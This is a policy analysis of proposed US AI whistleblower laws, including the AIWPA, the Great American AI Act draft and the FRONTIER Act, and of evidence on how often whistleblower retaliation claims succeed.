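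### What a worker could report

A worker could report any of three things, and would need only a reasonable belief that she was right:

- **A security vulnerability:** a lapse that could let someone steal or otherwise acquire AI technology at or beyond the state of the art.
- **A violation of federal law:** any violation related to the development, deployment or use of AI, or committed in the course of it.
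- **A failure to deal with a danger:** a "failure to appropriately respond" to a danger from AI, if that danger is substantial and specific and threatens national security or the public's health or safety.

A worker who reports a security vulnerability wouldn't have to show that theft of the model would endanger anyone. But this category wouldn't cover the engineer whose model can attack other people's computers, because she didn't find a weakness in the model's own security.

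The AIWPA's category for federal violations would fill a gap in securities law. Today, an employee of a private company who tells only her manager that the company has misled investors about a safety test usually has no federal claim for retaliation, but the AIWPA would give her one.

The category for dangers would help someone whose company has broken no law. It sets no minimum number of deaths or amount of damage, but the danger must be substantial and specific, so Bullock and Arnold expect the bill would probably not protect reports of highly speculative future harms.

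The words "failure to appropriately respond" make this category harder to use. In *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, an analysis published by the AI Whistleblower Initiative, Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) support the bill but want Congress to delete those words, which they call unprecedented in federal whistleblower law. They argue that a worker would have to show both that there was a danger and that her company responded inadequately, and that the company could defend itself by pointing to any response, however cosmetic.

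They somewhat overstate the worker's burden, since she would need only a reasonable belief that the response was inadequate. But the wording could leave her first warning unprotected. If an engineer tells her manager about a flaw and he fires her the same day, the company can say that it had not yet failed to respond when she spoke. Deleting the words would solve this.

### Where a worker could report

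Under the AIWPA, a worker could report a concern to the Attorney General, the appropriate regulatory official, a regulatory or law enforcement agency, or any member or committee of Congress. Inside the company, she could tell a supervisor or anyone she reasonably believes has authority to investigate or address the problem. She wouldn't have to report internally first.

The list may leave out the federal center that tests AI models. Because its tests are voluntary, a company could argue that the center isn't a "regulatory agency". An engineer would be safer writing to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) or a member of Congress. The bill doesn't protect reports to journalists or watchdog groups.

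### A claim in version A, from complaint to judgment

In version A, the company has broken no law and the engineer warns a federal agency. Suppose the AIWPA is in force. The engineer tells her manager about the model, he does nothing, and she then writes to the FTC. The company fires her on 1 June 2027, and she complains to the Department of Labor on 1 July.

The AIWPA borrows its complaint procedure from section 42121(b) of title 49 of the U.S. Code, which Congress wrote for airline workers. The bill sets no deadline for filing a complaint, so that section's 90-day deadline would apply.

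| Step | Time allowed | Date in this case |
|---|---|---|
| She complains to the Department of Labor | 90 days from her dismissal | By 30 August 2027 |
| The department investigates and decides whether she has reasonable cause | 60 days from her complaint | By 30 August 2027 |
| Either side objects and asks for a hearing | 30 days from the department's findings | By 29 September 2027 |
| She moves the case to federal court if the department has made no final decision | After 180 days from her complaint | From late December 2027 |
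| She reaches the safest deadline for suing in court | Three years from learning the relevant facts | 1 June 2030 |

The 90-day limit for complaining to the department is easy to miss, because the bill mentions only the much longer periods for going to court. Gitau and colleagues also list only those longer periods in their assessment. But a worker must complain to the department before going to court, so someone who spends four months looking for a lawyer could lose her claim. Sarbanes-Oxley gives employees of listed companies 180 days to complain.

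The deadlines for suing in court are also unclear. The bill bars a lawsuit more than six years after the retaliation "or" more than three years after the worker knew, or should have known, the relevant facts. A literal reading would bar the lawsuit once either period ends, but Gitau and colleagues assume that the worker has until the later one ends. A further ten-year limit supports their reading, since it would have no effect if every claim expired within six years. A dismissed engineer usually knows the relevant facts on the day she loses her job, so she would still be safer suing within three years.

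If the department finds reasonable cause to believe that the company retaliated, it can order the company to take her back while the case continues. The order stays in effect even if the company objects, but it may be hard to enforce. In *Bechtel v. Competitive Technologies* (2006), a divided federal appeals court declined to enforce a similar order under Sarbanes-Oxley, which uses the same procedure.

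If the department hasn't reached a final decision within 180 days, and the worker didn't cause the delay in bad faith, she can take the case to a federal district court and ask for a jury. If the department reaches a final decision before she sues, she loses that option, and the losing side can only ask a federal appeals court to review the decision.

To win, she would have to show that her report to the FTC contributed to her dismissal, under the same burdens of proof as in Sarbanes-Oxley. The company would probably also argue that the bill didn't protect her report. Her test results would be good evidence of a specific danger, and her manager's silence would help show that the company had not responded appropriately. Her case would be weaker if the company had added a safeguard that she considered useless but other engineers thought adequate.

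### What she could recover

Under the AIWPA, a worker who wins before the Labor Department or in court gets her job back with the same seniority, twice her lost pay with interest, compensation for other losses, and her legal costs. Sarbanes-Oxley also provides back pay with interest, but doesn't double it.

The value of a back pay award at AI companies depends heavily on whether courts count equity. Gitau and colleagues cite self-reported median pay of about $557,000 a year for engineers at Anthropic, with 44% to 57% of it in equity. For an engineer earning that amount who was out of work for a year, double back pay would be about $1.1 million if a court counted equity, and between $480,000 and $620,000 if it didn't.

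Few cases address unvested equity, and courts have often treated its loss as speculative. Gitau and colleagues therefore want the bill to mention equity explicitly. They suggest that a remedy might otherwise cover only 20% to 30% of the real loss. At the pay they cite, doubling the cash would cover most or all of one year's loss. Their estimate is more plausible for someone who loses several years of unvested shares, or whose shares have risen sharply since the company granted them.

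The AIWPA may not stop a company from canceling a former employee's vested shares because she went to a regulator. The bill forbids discrimination in the terms of "post-employment", which could cover such a clawback, but Sayidali and colleagues think a court might not read it that way. They ask Congress to add a sentence making these clawbacks unlawful retaliation.

### What would happen to NDAs

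A worker could not waive her rights under the AIWPA by contract, and a company could not make her go to arbitration before seeking relief. The bill mentions arbitration expressly, as the Supreme Court requires.

Under the bill, a company could still ask its staff to sign a broad NDA. OpenAI could still have offered the exit agreements it used until 2024. Those agreements could have forbidden public criticism, but they couldn't have taken away an employee's right to report a danger to an agency. The threat to Daniel Kokotajlo's equity would probably not have counted as retaliation, because OpenAI made it to get his signature, not because he had reported anything to a regulator.

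Gitau and colleagues would add a ban on impeding reports, modeled on the SEC's Rule 21F-17. Companies could not impose or keep an agreement that a worker could reasonably understand as forbidding a protected report. The ban would help a worker who is still deciding whether to speak and doesn't know that her NDA is unenforceable.

But the proposed clause doesn't name an agency to enforce it, whereas Rule 21F-17 is enforced by the SEC. A worker who signs an unlawful NDA and stays silent has lost no pay, so she has little reason to bring a case herself. Congress would need to give the Department of Labor or another agency the power to enforce the clause.

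Trade secret law could also limit the bill's protection. The AIWPA protects only a "lawful act" and doesn't define the term. The existing federal immunity for disclosing trade secrets covers only suspected violations of law. In version A, the company could argue that the engineer acted unlawfully when she sent her test results to the FTC, because she had no immunity. A court might well reject this argument, since accepting it would undo much of the bill's protection for reports of lawful dangers. Congress could remove the doubt by extending the immunity to every report that the AIWPA protects.

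### Outside evaluators

AI companies rely on outside organizations to test their models before release, often without paying them. A researcher at one of these organizations may learn that a company reported only its favorable results or designed a test that would understate what its model could do. If she raised the problem and the company cut off her access to the model in response, she would have no claim against it under the AIWPA, because the bill defines an employer as someone who pays the worker.

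She would still have some protection from her own employer, because the bill doesn't require the danger or violation to be at the worker's own company. If the testing organization fired her for reporting the AI company to a federal agency, perhaps because it feared losing access, she could bring a claim against the organization. But the bill protects internal reports only within the organization that employs her, so it would not protect a warning to the AI company's managers.

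Gitau and colleagues propose covering anyone who has access to a company's non-public AI system, or to related safety information, under a written agreement with the company. They would also extend the ban on retaliation to any entity that can influence the person's work on a developer's systems under a written contract. An AI company could still end a tester's access for ordinary reasons, such as a breach of security rules, but not because the tester had reported a danger.

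This would not protect academics and hobbyists who probe public models without any special agreement. Sayidali and colleagues note that a company can suspend their accounts or sue them. Protecting these people would be harder, because almost any user could claim to be testing a model for safety.

### Other gaps in the AIWPA

The AIWPA covers violations of federal law but not state law, so an engineer who reports only that a company broke the safety framework SB 53 makes it publish and follow would have no claim under the AIWPA. Gitau and colleagues want the bill to cover violations of state AI laws too. California employees can already sue under section 1102.5 of the state's Labor Code for retaliation over such a report, but their employer may be able to force the case into arbitration, which a federal claim would let them avoid.

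Gitau and colleagues propose several other additions:

- **Fines:** The Secretary of Labor could fine an organization up to 1% of its worldwide annual revenue for each act of retaliation, and an individual up to $10,000.
- **Criminal penalties:** A manager who knowingly and willfully retaliates could go to prison for up to a year, or up to five if the worker had reported a substantial and specific danger.
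- **A presumption of retaliation:** If a company punishes someone within 90 days of a report, it would have to rebut the presumption that the report was the reason.
- **Visas:** A worker whose immigration status is at risk because of retaliation could stay and work in the country for up to two years, and longer while her complaint is pending.
- **Court orders:** A worker could keep her job during the case if there was reasonable cause to believe the company had retaliated.
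- **Refusals and help for colleagues:** The bill would protect people who refuse an order they reasonably believe is unlawful, or who help a colleague make a report.

The fines would be far larger than those in existing whistleblower law. A fine of 1% of revenue would be $50 million for a company with $5 billion in revenue, while the SEC's penalty against J.P. Morgan Securities over its customer agreements was $18 million. A $50 million fine for one dismissal may be hard to get through Congress, but double back pay alone would cost a large AI company very little.

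The visa proposal addresses a problem that money can't solve. An employee on an H-1B visa, a common work visa for skilled foreigners, may have to leave the country soon after losing her job, and winning her case two years later wouldn't undo that.

Gitau and colleagues would also protect some disclosures to the public. A worker could go to the press if she had reported internally or to an authority and nobody had taken adequate action within a reasonable time. She could go to the press without reporting first if she reasonably believed that the danger was imminent and serious, or that reporting through the usual channels would be futile or lead to retaliation or concealment. They would not protect disclosures of classified information.

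This could protect the engineer in version D, who tells her manager, sees nothing happen and then tells a journalist. Under EU law, she would normally need to try an authority before the press to be protected. US federal employees already have some protection for disclosing directly to the public, although Gitau and colleagues describe such disclosure as unprecedented in the United States. In *Department of Homeland Security v. MacLean* (2015), the Supreme Court sided with an air marshal who had told a journalist about a plan to cut security on flights. Extending such protection to employees of private companies would still be a large change.

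### The Great American AI Act

On 2 June 2026, Obernolte and Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). Its whistleblower section copies most of the AIWPA, including the people it covers, the complaint procedure, double back pay and the limits on waivers and arbitration, but changes what a worker can report.

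The draft defines an "AI violation" as a violation of federal law only, dropping security vulnerabilities and the failure to respond to a danger. It instead protects "any other lawful disclosure or protected conduct" under two paragraphs of the law on federal employees. One of those paragraphs covers reports of a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, so the draft may protect the engineer's warning without requiring her to show that the company responded badly.

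The cross-reference is a risky way to do this. A company could argue that those paragraphs protect only people who work for the government. If a court rejected that argument, the draft could protect far more than AI workers, because the paragraphs cover dangers and violations of every kind. Read literally, the draft might protect a factory worker who reports a faulty boiler. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office describes a much narrower rule, for workers who report "a violation of federal AI law", and doesn't mention dangers. If Trahan and Obernolte meant to protect warnings about dangers that break no law, they should write that into the definition.

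The rest of the draft would give workers more federal violations to report. Federal law would require large frontier developers to publish and follow a safety framework, so an engineer in any state could report a breach. The draft would also have the federal testing center license the organizations that audit AI companies. This would make the center look much more like a regulatory agency, which would make it safer for workers to report to it.

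### The FRONTIER Act

Obernolte left the whistleblower section out of his next bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), introduced in July. The bill has no ban on retaliation, but it would require large developers to publish and follow safety frameworks, pay for independent audits and report critical safety incidents to the Commerce Department.

The FRONTIER Act would also let members of the public, including employees, report critical safety incidents confidentially. But an official would have to review developers' reports and could ignore the public's. The channel is also less useful for warning of a possible incident than for reporting one that has happened. An engineer who finds that a model could break into outside systems may have no incident to report if the model hasn't yet escaped anyone's control.

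The omission is odd because the bill would let the government act on a warning. The Secretary of Commerce could order a company to suspend or restrict a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. An initial order could last up to 45 days, and the Secretary could follow it with renewable 90-day orders. A company that disobeyed could owe up to $10 million a day. The Secretary might depend on an insider to learn of the risk in time, but the bill would not stop the company from firing that person.

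### How preemption would affect SB 53

The AIWPA has no clause preempting (displacing) state law, so a worker in California could use it alongside SB 53. The two broader bills would preempt some state laws.

The Great American AI Act would bar states from enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. It would preserve state laws of general application, court-made claims such as wrongful discharge, and laws on what happens once a company deploys a model. The bar would end after three years unless Congress renewed it, but the federal whistleblower protections would stay.

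It is unclear whether SB 53's ban on retaliation would survive. California could argue that the ban regulates how companies treat employees, not how they develop models. A company could answer that the ban applies only to frontier developers and exists to control the risks of their models. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* lists general labor and workplace protections among the laws that would remain. But it favors the company's reading when it names SB 53 as a law that the draft would "federalize" and describes whistleblower protection as a standard that belongs at the federal level.

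The FRONTIER Act is less likely to preempt the ban itself. It would preempt state requirements on outside audits, incident reporting, and what developers disclose about catastrophic risks. A ban on firing a whistleblower fits none of these categories. A company might have a better argument that the Act preempts SB 53's rules for its anonymous reporting channel. Those rules require the company to tell the person who made a report how it is responding to a possible catastrophic risk, which is arguably a disclosure about how it manages such risks.

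Both bills could still weaken whistleblower protection by displacing the safety duties whose violations workers can report. Section 1102.5 would survive as a general law, and it also covers reports of federal violations, so a product engineer in California could report a breach of a federal framework requirement instead of a breach of SB 53.

Under the FRONTIER Act, though, she might have to wait. The federal duty to publish and follow a framework would begin up to a year after the bill became law, but the preemption clause has no such delay. In the meantime, California might be unable to enforce its own framework requirement, with no federal one in its place. The bill preempts only "new substantive obligations", so California could argue that SB 53's older duties would remain. But the bill also bars states from enforcing preempted requirements, which suggests it could apply to laws already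 in force.

New York's section 740 and Illinois's Whistleblower Act apply to every industry, so neither bill should displace them. Workers in those states could still report a substantial and specific danger even if Congress passed the FRONTIER Act without whistleblower protection.

### The engineer's case under the federal bills

In the table, the engineer works for a large frontier developer and has already told her manager. The table leaves out the FRONTIER Act because that bill wouldn't protect her in any version.

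| Version | AIWPA | Great American AI Act draft |
|---|---|---|
| A: no law broken; she tells a federal agency | Protected, if she reasonably believes that the danger is substantial and specific and the response inadequate | Probably protected, through the standard for federal employees |
| B: the company misled investors; she tells the authorities | Protected | Protected |
| C: the company breached its safety framework; she tells the authorities | Protected only if she reasonably believes that the breach also broke federal law or left a danger unaddressed | Protected, because federal law would require the company to follow its framework |
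| D: she tells a journalist | Not protected | Not protected |

In version A, the AIWPA would help her most if she worked in a state without a law like New York's and her company had no federal contract. In version B, it would help her most if she worked at a private company and told only her manager before losing her job.

### Where the bills stood in December 2026

Grassley and Senator Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, introduced nearly identical protections in June 2026 as an amendment to the National Defense Authorization Act, the yearly defense bill, according to Sayidali and colleagues. Sayidali and colleagues thought this gave the proposal its best chance of reaching a vote, because Congress treats the defense bill as must-pass. They also say the amendment would extend protection to contractors, though the AIWPA already covers them.

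Congress had not settled the defense bill by 1 December. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a push to add limits on AI chip exports, which the leaders of both parties in the House supported. The whistleblower amendment will become law with the defense bill only if the final text includes it.

Meanwhile, Trahan was rewriting the FRONTIER Act, and Obernolte had not agreed to her changes. Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, write that her version would preempt only state laws less strict than the federal one. That should leave SB 53's whistleblower protections in place, since the federal bill has none. The reported changes don't include a ban on retaliation.

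The AIWPA has little time left to pass outside the defense bill. The Senate can pass a bill quickly by unanimous consent, but one senator's objection can block that, and the House would still have to approve the same text. Any of these bills that Congress hasn't passed by 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then control both chambers. The AIWPA has had sponsors from both parties since 2025, so its chances may depend less on that change than those of the broader bills, which differ in how much state law they would displace.

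## How well do whistleblower protections work in practice?

Researchers have studied whistleblowing mainly in cases of fraud and workplace hazards, where legal protections predate the AI industry. Employees expose a good deal of wrongdoing in these areas, especially when they are legally entitled to a financial reward. But many whistleblowers say they lost their jobs for speaking up, and those who file retaliation complaints rarely get a ruling in their favor.

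### How much fraud employees expose

In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010) studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. They drew the cases from shareholder lawsuits, excluding those that were dismissed or settled for less than $3 million, and read about 800 news articles on each to find out who first exposed it. Someone other than the company's management or board exposed 152 of the cases. Employees exposed 17% of these, more than any other group. The media and industry regulators each exposed 13%, auditors about 10% and the SEC 7%.

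The method Dyck and colleagues used may undercount employees who exposed fraud. They credit the Enron case to the Texas edition of the Wall Street Journal, not to Sherron Watkins, the executive usually called the Enron whistleblower, because the newspaper reported on it first. They could also have missed employees who secretly tipped off a journalist. Because they could study only frauds that came to light, their figures don't show how many stayed hidden.

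Advocates sometimes give a much higher number. Ganz and Koch (2026), in *AI Whistleblowing Law*, write that whistleblower protections surface 40% of fraud, compared with 16.5% for internal audits. Those figures closely match a 2016 survey by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners, which measured how often tips reveal fraud, not how often legal protection produces a tip. The survey also counted tips from customers and suppliers as well as employees, and many of its cases involved staff stealing from their own company.

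Employees who spoke up often reported retaliation. In 37% of the 27 cases that employees exposed, the whistleblower's identity stayed secret. Of those whose names became public, 82% (about 14 of 17) said that their employer had fired them, pushed them to resign or significantly changed their duties. The sample is small, and the true risk may be higher because employees who expected the worst treatment probably kept quiet.

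Dyck and colleagues found no evidence that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act's ban on retaliation led employees to expose a larger share of frauds. However, they had only about two years of data from after Congress passed the Act, which is too little to test a new law well.

### Do lower risks and larger rewards bring more reports?

The effect of a ban on retaliation is hard to isolate because the ban usually starts for everyone on the same day. Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2020) instead studied large increases in unemployment benefits, which make losing a job less costly. After these increases, employees filed more safety complaints with the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the Labor Department agency that inspects workplaces. OSHA also found more violations and imposed more penalties, so at least some of the extra complaints were valid. The effect was concentrated at companies with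 weaker employee relations and internal controls, where retaliation is more likely.

Employee complaints trigger more than half of OSHA's inspections, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *How Racial Disparities Affect the Processing of Whistleblower Complaints* (2025).

*The effects of retaliation costs on employee whistleblowing*, an abstract of the same research, estimates that a law that completely prevented whistleblowers from losing their jobs would raise the number of complaints by 36.9%. No actual law prevents every such job loss. We can also infer little about AI engineers from the size of the effect, since some of them earn more in two hours than California's maximum unemployment benefit of $450 a week.

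The evidence on rewards is stronger. The government pays for much of American healthcare, so people who expose fraud there can more often claim a reward under the False Claims Act. Dyck and colleagues found that employees exposed 41% of the frauds in healthcare and 14% in other industries. The gap remained after they accounted for how heavily an industry was regulated and how hierarchical its companies were. Healthcare also didn't have a larger share of frivolous lawsuits.

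Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2021), in *Cash-for-information whistleblower programs*, studied the effects of appeals court decisions that increased financial incentives for whistleblowers under the False Claims Act. Whistleblowers then filed more lawsuits, and the government joined a larger percentage of them. If bigger rewards had mainly attracted opportunists, that percentage should have fallen.

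Few people collect a reward, and they wait a long time for it. The SEC received 24,980 tips in the 2024 fiscal year and awarded about $255 million to 47 people. These figures don't give a reliable success rate, because two people sent more than 14,000 of the tips and awards usually relate to tips from earlier years. Whistleblowers can apply for an award only after the SEC posts a notice of a successful case. Rewards under the False Claims Act are also slow. Three whistleblowers in Dyck and colleagues' sample waited five to ten years to receive $35 million, $35 million and $70 million.

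### How often retaliation complaints succeed

OSHA also investigates retaliation complaints under Sarbanes-Oxley and about two dozen other laws. *Unfulfilled Expectations* (Moberly, 2007) examined every Sarbanes-Oxley complaint filed in the law's first three years. OSHA decided 361 of them and found for the employee in 13, or 3.6%. Employees who went on to a hearing before a Labor Department administrative judge won 6 of 93 decisions.

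The results have not improved since. By May 2011, OSHA had found merit in 21 Sarbanes-Oxley complaints and dismissed 1,211, according to the Center for Public Integrity (2011). The table gives more recent results, calculated from OSHA figures for fiscal years 2018 to 2023. It includes airline workers because the AIWPA would borrow their complaint procedure, and nuclear workers because they may be warning of an accident that hasn't happened.

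| Law | Outcomes | Found to have merit | Settled | Dismissed | Withdrawn | Moved to federal court |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarbanes-Oxley | 803 | 1.1% | 19.4% | 58.0% | 10.3% | 11.1% |
| Airline safety | 484 | 2.7% | 16.7% | 68.2% | 12.4% | 0% |
| Nuclear safety | 159 | 1.3% | 27.0% | 57.2% | 10.7% | 3.8% |
| Workplace safety, section 11(c) | 12,957 | 0.8% | 26.6% | 53.8% | 18.9% | 0% |

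Across all the whistleblower laws it enforces, OSHA recorded 3,649 outcomes in 2023. Of these, 23 were findings of merit, 868 were settlements and 2,154 were dismissals. In May 2026 OSHA still listed 2023 as the latest year on its statistics page.

The success rate is low either way, but it depends heavily on how settlements are counted. OSHA classes them as a positive outcome for the worker, which raises the 2023 rate from 0.6% to 24%. But a company may settle because it expects to lose, because it wants to avoid bad publicity or because a small payment costs less than a lawyer. Moberly could not tell these cases apart because the department had not released the settlement amounts. OSHA's figures also leave out the outcomes of cases that workers take to federal court, which may include some of the strongest claims.

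Lawyers for employers blame the low success rate on weak complaints (Center for Public Integrity, 2010). That is surely part of the explanation, and Moberly accepts that he can't tell from his data how many complaints deserved to win. But he also found that OSHA rejected about two-thirds of the cases on legal or procedural grounds, without deciding why the company had punished the employee. Of the employees who lost at OSHA, 18% had missed the deadline, which was then 90 days.

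Congress extended that deadline to 180 days in 2010 and made clear that the law covered subsidiaries of listed companies. But among the complaints that OSHA either upheld or dismissed, the share it upheld fell from 3.6% in the early years to 1.9% between 2018 and 2023. This suggests that the earlier rules were not the main problem, although more of the good cases may now settle, since the share of settlements rose from 11.6% to 19.4%.

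Poor investigations could also explain some of the losses, since an investigator who hasn't done the basic work can't reliably tell a weak complaint from a strong one. The Labor Department's inspector general reviewed cases from the year to October 2009 and found that about 80% of investigations lacked at least one of eight essential elements, according to Safety+Health's *OIG report criticizes OSHA’s whistleblower program*.

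OSHA's whistleblower staff shrank from 145 in 2023 to 114 in 2025, while the number of complaints it took up rose to 3,352, according to Conn Maciel Carey's *Proposed Changes to DOL’s Administration of Whistleblower Protections*. That is about 29 new complaints per employee, up from 22. In its 2027 budget, the White House proposed moving most of OSHA's whistleblower work to an expanded Office of Civil Rights in the Labor Department. Conn Maciel Carey reports that 38 of the 114 employees would move with it. If Congress passed the AIWPA, complaints from AI workers might go to that office too.

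### Why retaliation is hard to prove

A manager who fires someone for raising a safety concern rarely puts that reason in writing, so the worker usually has to rely on the timing of the dismissal and on records that the company holds. Her chances of winning depend partly on how strong a link the law requires between her report and the dismissal.

Section 11(c) uses the stricter "but-for" test, while Sarbanes-Oxley, SB 53 and the AIWPA use the "contributing factor" test.

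Suppose the engineer's manager was already considering laying her off when she warned him about the model. A court concludes that the warning influenced him, but that there is a 60% chance he would have dismissed her without it. She loses under the but-for test, because she probably would have lost her job anyway. She wins under the contributing factor test, because the warning played some part and the company has to show that her dismissal was highly probable without it, which a 60% chance doesn't satisfy. Courts don't calculate odds this way, but the example shows that doubt about what would have happened without the warning can favor the company under the first test and the engineer under the second.

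Under a 2023 California law that also helps workers, if a company punishes an employee within 90 days of a report protected by section 1102.5, a court presumes that the company retaliated, and the company has to give a legitimate reason for the punishment. Timing may be weaker evidence for safety researchers, because they raise concerns as part of their jobs and the company can point to many earlier warnings for which it punished nobody.

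When OSHA decided causation in early Sarbanes-Oxley cases, it found for the employee 10.7% of the time, while Labor Department judges did so 55.6% of the time. Moberly concludes that OSHA misapplied the causation test, which favors employees, partly because the agency lacked resources. However, the judges decided causation in only a handful of cases, and these may have been stronger because many employees had already settled or withdrawn.

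### Two disputed dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher on its team for controlling future AI systems, in April 2024. Press reports said the company had accused him of leaking information. Aschenbrenner told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that June that he had written a memo warning that the company's security was too weak to stop foreign spies from stealing its secrets, and had shared it with board members after a security incident. He said the company then gave him a formal warning, and later told him that the memo was the reason it was firing him instead of warning him again. According to Aschenbrenner, the alleged leak was a brainstorming document about safety that he had sent to three outside researchers after removing anything sensitive.

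OpenAI told the New York Times that the security concerns he had raised did not lead to his departure. It also disputed his description of its security and said it had dealt with the incident and told the board about it before he joined.

If both the memo and the document influenced the decision, the legal test could determine who wins. Under the but-for test, Aschenbrenner would lose if the company would probably have fired him over the document alone. The contributing factor test would require much stronger proof of this from the company. But his case might never have reached the question of why he was fired, because OpenAI was a private company, SB 53 did not exist, and section 1102.5 protected his memo only if he reasonably believed that the weak security broke a law. The AIWPA would cover such a memo as a report of a security vulnerability.

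Sayidali and colleagues report that OpenAI fired a safety executive in January 2026, soon after she objected to a product launch, and that she had also raised concerns about child safety. The company denied any connection between her concerns and the firing, and said she had discriminated against a male employee on the basis of sex, which she denies. If section 1102.5 protected her objections, the timing would probably entitle her to California's presumption of retaliation, and the company could then offer evidence for its own explanation. A dismissal soon after an objection is a reason to investigate, but a colleague could also make an honest complaint in the same few weeks.

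### From fraud to warnings about AI

Little public evidence shows whether AI workers know their rights or trust the people who would receive their reports. *The Effects of Regulators Press Releases on Employee Whistleblowing* (Heese and Leonelli, 2025) reports that employees in other industries are often unaware of regulators' whistleblower programs, doubt that anyone will investigate and fear retaliation. Ganz and Koch think the main deterrent is the belief that nobody will act, but they cite no survey of AI workers to support this. A good survey would be hard to carry out because people who answer an advocacy group's questions may be unusually unhappy with their employer, while those who fear their employer most may not answer.

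The figures on who exposes fraud apply poorly to warnings about future harm. An investigator can show that a company lied by comparing its accounts with its bank records. But if an engineer warns that a model could attack hospitals, the company adds a safeguard, and no attack follows, her warning may have prevented a disaster or may have been mistaken. Researchers therefore can't compile a list of correct warnings about AI as Dyck and colleagues did for frauds. The evidence on rewards has a similar limit, because rewards depend on money that the government collects, and a warning that averts a disaster may produce none.

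Complaints about workplace hazards are a closer comparison, since they often concern injuries that haven't happened yet. But an OSHA inspector can visit a factory, check a machine against a written rule and fine the owner. More reports led to more penalties partly because OSHA had rules to enforce. No federal agency has comparable rules on which capabilities an AI model may have.

The evidence on retaliation should apply better to AI workers, because it concerns how companies treat people who cause trouble for them. Nuclear workers, whose warnings can also concern unlikely disasters, got a ruling in their favor in only 2 of the 159 outcomes in the table. Dyck and colleagues found that many fraud whistleblowers had to change industries. Only a few companies train the most advanced models, so a safety researcher dismissed by one of them has few similar employers to turn to. Many AI engineers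 could find well-paid work elsewhere in technology, which reduces the financial risk, but they would lose access to the unreleased models they were worried about.

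## Is a law specific to AI needed?

Workers seldom win retaliation cases under the laws that already exist, so it isn't obvious that one more statute would help. Its supporters include Senator Grassley and 22 advocacy groups that wrote to the Senate committee responsible for his AI Whistleblower Protection Act (AIWPA), according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. Their points, together with those in the Institute for Law & AI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, make up an argument in five steps:

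1. People inside AI companies know things about safety that outsiders don't.
2. Some serious dangers break no law.
3. Most existing protections cover only reports of a violation.
4. Agencies can't close that gap with the powers they have.
5. So legislators need to pass a statute.

### What insiders know

Senator Chris Coons, who supports the AIWPA, said that technology companies know far more about the risks of their products than regulators, independent researchers or the public do (Office of Senator Coons, 2025). The gap is widest before a model is released. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* points out that a company may use a dangerous model internally for some time, while no customer or outside researcher can see it.

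The best objection is that a government can demand the information from companies. California already requires frontier developers to report critical safety incidents, and the FTC has subpoenaed documents from Anthropic and OpenAI. The company has all the test results, while an engineer may have only a few and may not know about a safeguard that another team has added.

But the company also writes the reports it sends to regulators, and an official who reads one can't see what the company left out. Disclosure rules therefore make insiders more useful, because someone has to notice when a disclosure is false.

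### Dangers that break no law

The Institute for Law & AI gives the example of a model that, with a little manipulation, offers extremely effective help to someone making a biological weapon. The company sees this in its own tests and releases the model anyway. Gantt's less extreme example is chatbots that create emotional attachments in their users and contribute to psychotic episodes.

New laws are reducing the range of dangerous conduct that is legal. A company that releases a model recklessly may now break the law by violating its own safety framework, which California requires it to follow, or by making a false statement about catastrophic risk. One could also argue that if conduct is dangerous enough to report, legislators should ban it.

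However, a company can comply with a weak framework and still release a model that its own engineers consider dangerous. Legislators also can't legislate against a danger they don't know about. The 22 groups wrote that past disclosures by technology workers often concerned conduct that was "dangerous but not yet illegal", and that those disclosures gave policymakers the evidence to act.

### Protections that depend on a violation

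The third step has some large exceptions. New York and Illinois protect any employee who reports a substantial and specific danger, and federal law does the same for employees of government contractors if they report to the right office. An engineer at a company that sells to the government might have the federal protection in any state.

The exceptions leave out many of the employees working on the most advanced models. Most of those employees are in California, according to the Institute for Law & AI. There, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code covers only reports of violations, and SB 53 covers reports of a danger only when they come from certain safety staff.

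A worker also has to know which exception applies to her before she speaks. The institute expects a new statute to lead some people who were already protected to come forward, because they would hear about the statute in the news. This is plausible, but nobody has tested it on AI workers.

### What agencies can't do alone

The SEC is the best counterexample to the fourth step, because its Rule 21F-17 has changed employment contracts across the economy.

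Even so, an agency can't give a worker her own right to sue, and its next leaders can stop enforcing its rules. The fourth step is therefore right about a worker's claim for her job but only partly right about the contracts that keep her quiet.

If all four premises are true, they show that some statute is needed, but not that it has to be about AI or that it would achieve much without other laws.

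### The case that existing law is enough

The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups opposed SB 53 partly because the state's whistleblower law, section 1102.5, already covered AI companies. The Consumer Technology Association also publicly opposed the bill, according to Transformer. The argument about existing law has since become stronger, because section 1102.5 now protects employees who report a breach of a safety framework that SB 53 requires.

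Someone who takes this view could add that the problem is too little enforcement of existing laws. OSHA rarely finds for the worker, and its whistleblower staff has shrunk. The AIWPA would send new complaints to the Department of Labor, which includes OSHA, so Congress might help workers more by paying for investigators than by passing the bill.

More investigators would help an engineer whose report the law already covers. But in version A of the engineer's case, where the company has broken no law, a better investigator might only reject her complaint sooner. Bullock and Arnold were right to advise California that a new law would probably be redundant unless it covered more than violations of the law.

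The free-market argument for leaving AI workers' contracts alone is reasonable for salary or holidays, but much weaker when a contract hides a danger to other people, because they never agreed to it. A critic might argue that American law generally lets adults sign away their rights, and that AI engineers are well-paid people who can read a contract and work elsewhere.

Few people on that side of politics seem to press this argument. The Institute for Law & AI found whistleblower protection less controversial than expected among industry figures who usually oppose regulation. Some prominent opponents of SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, approved of an early version of SB 53. Another California bill, SB 813, would have let private organizations set standards for AI companies, but would still have required those organizations to explain how they would enforce whistleblower protections.

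### A danger standard for every industry

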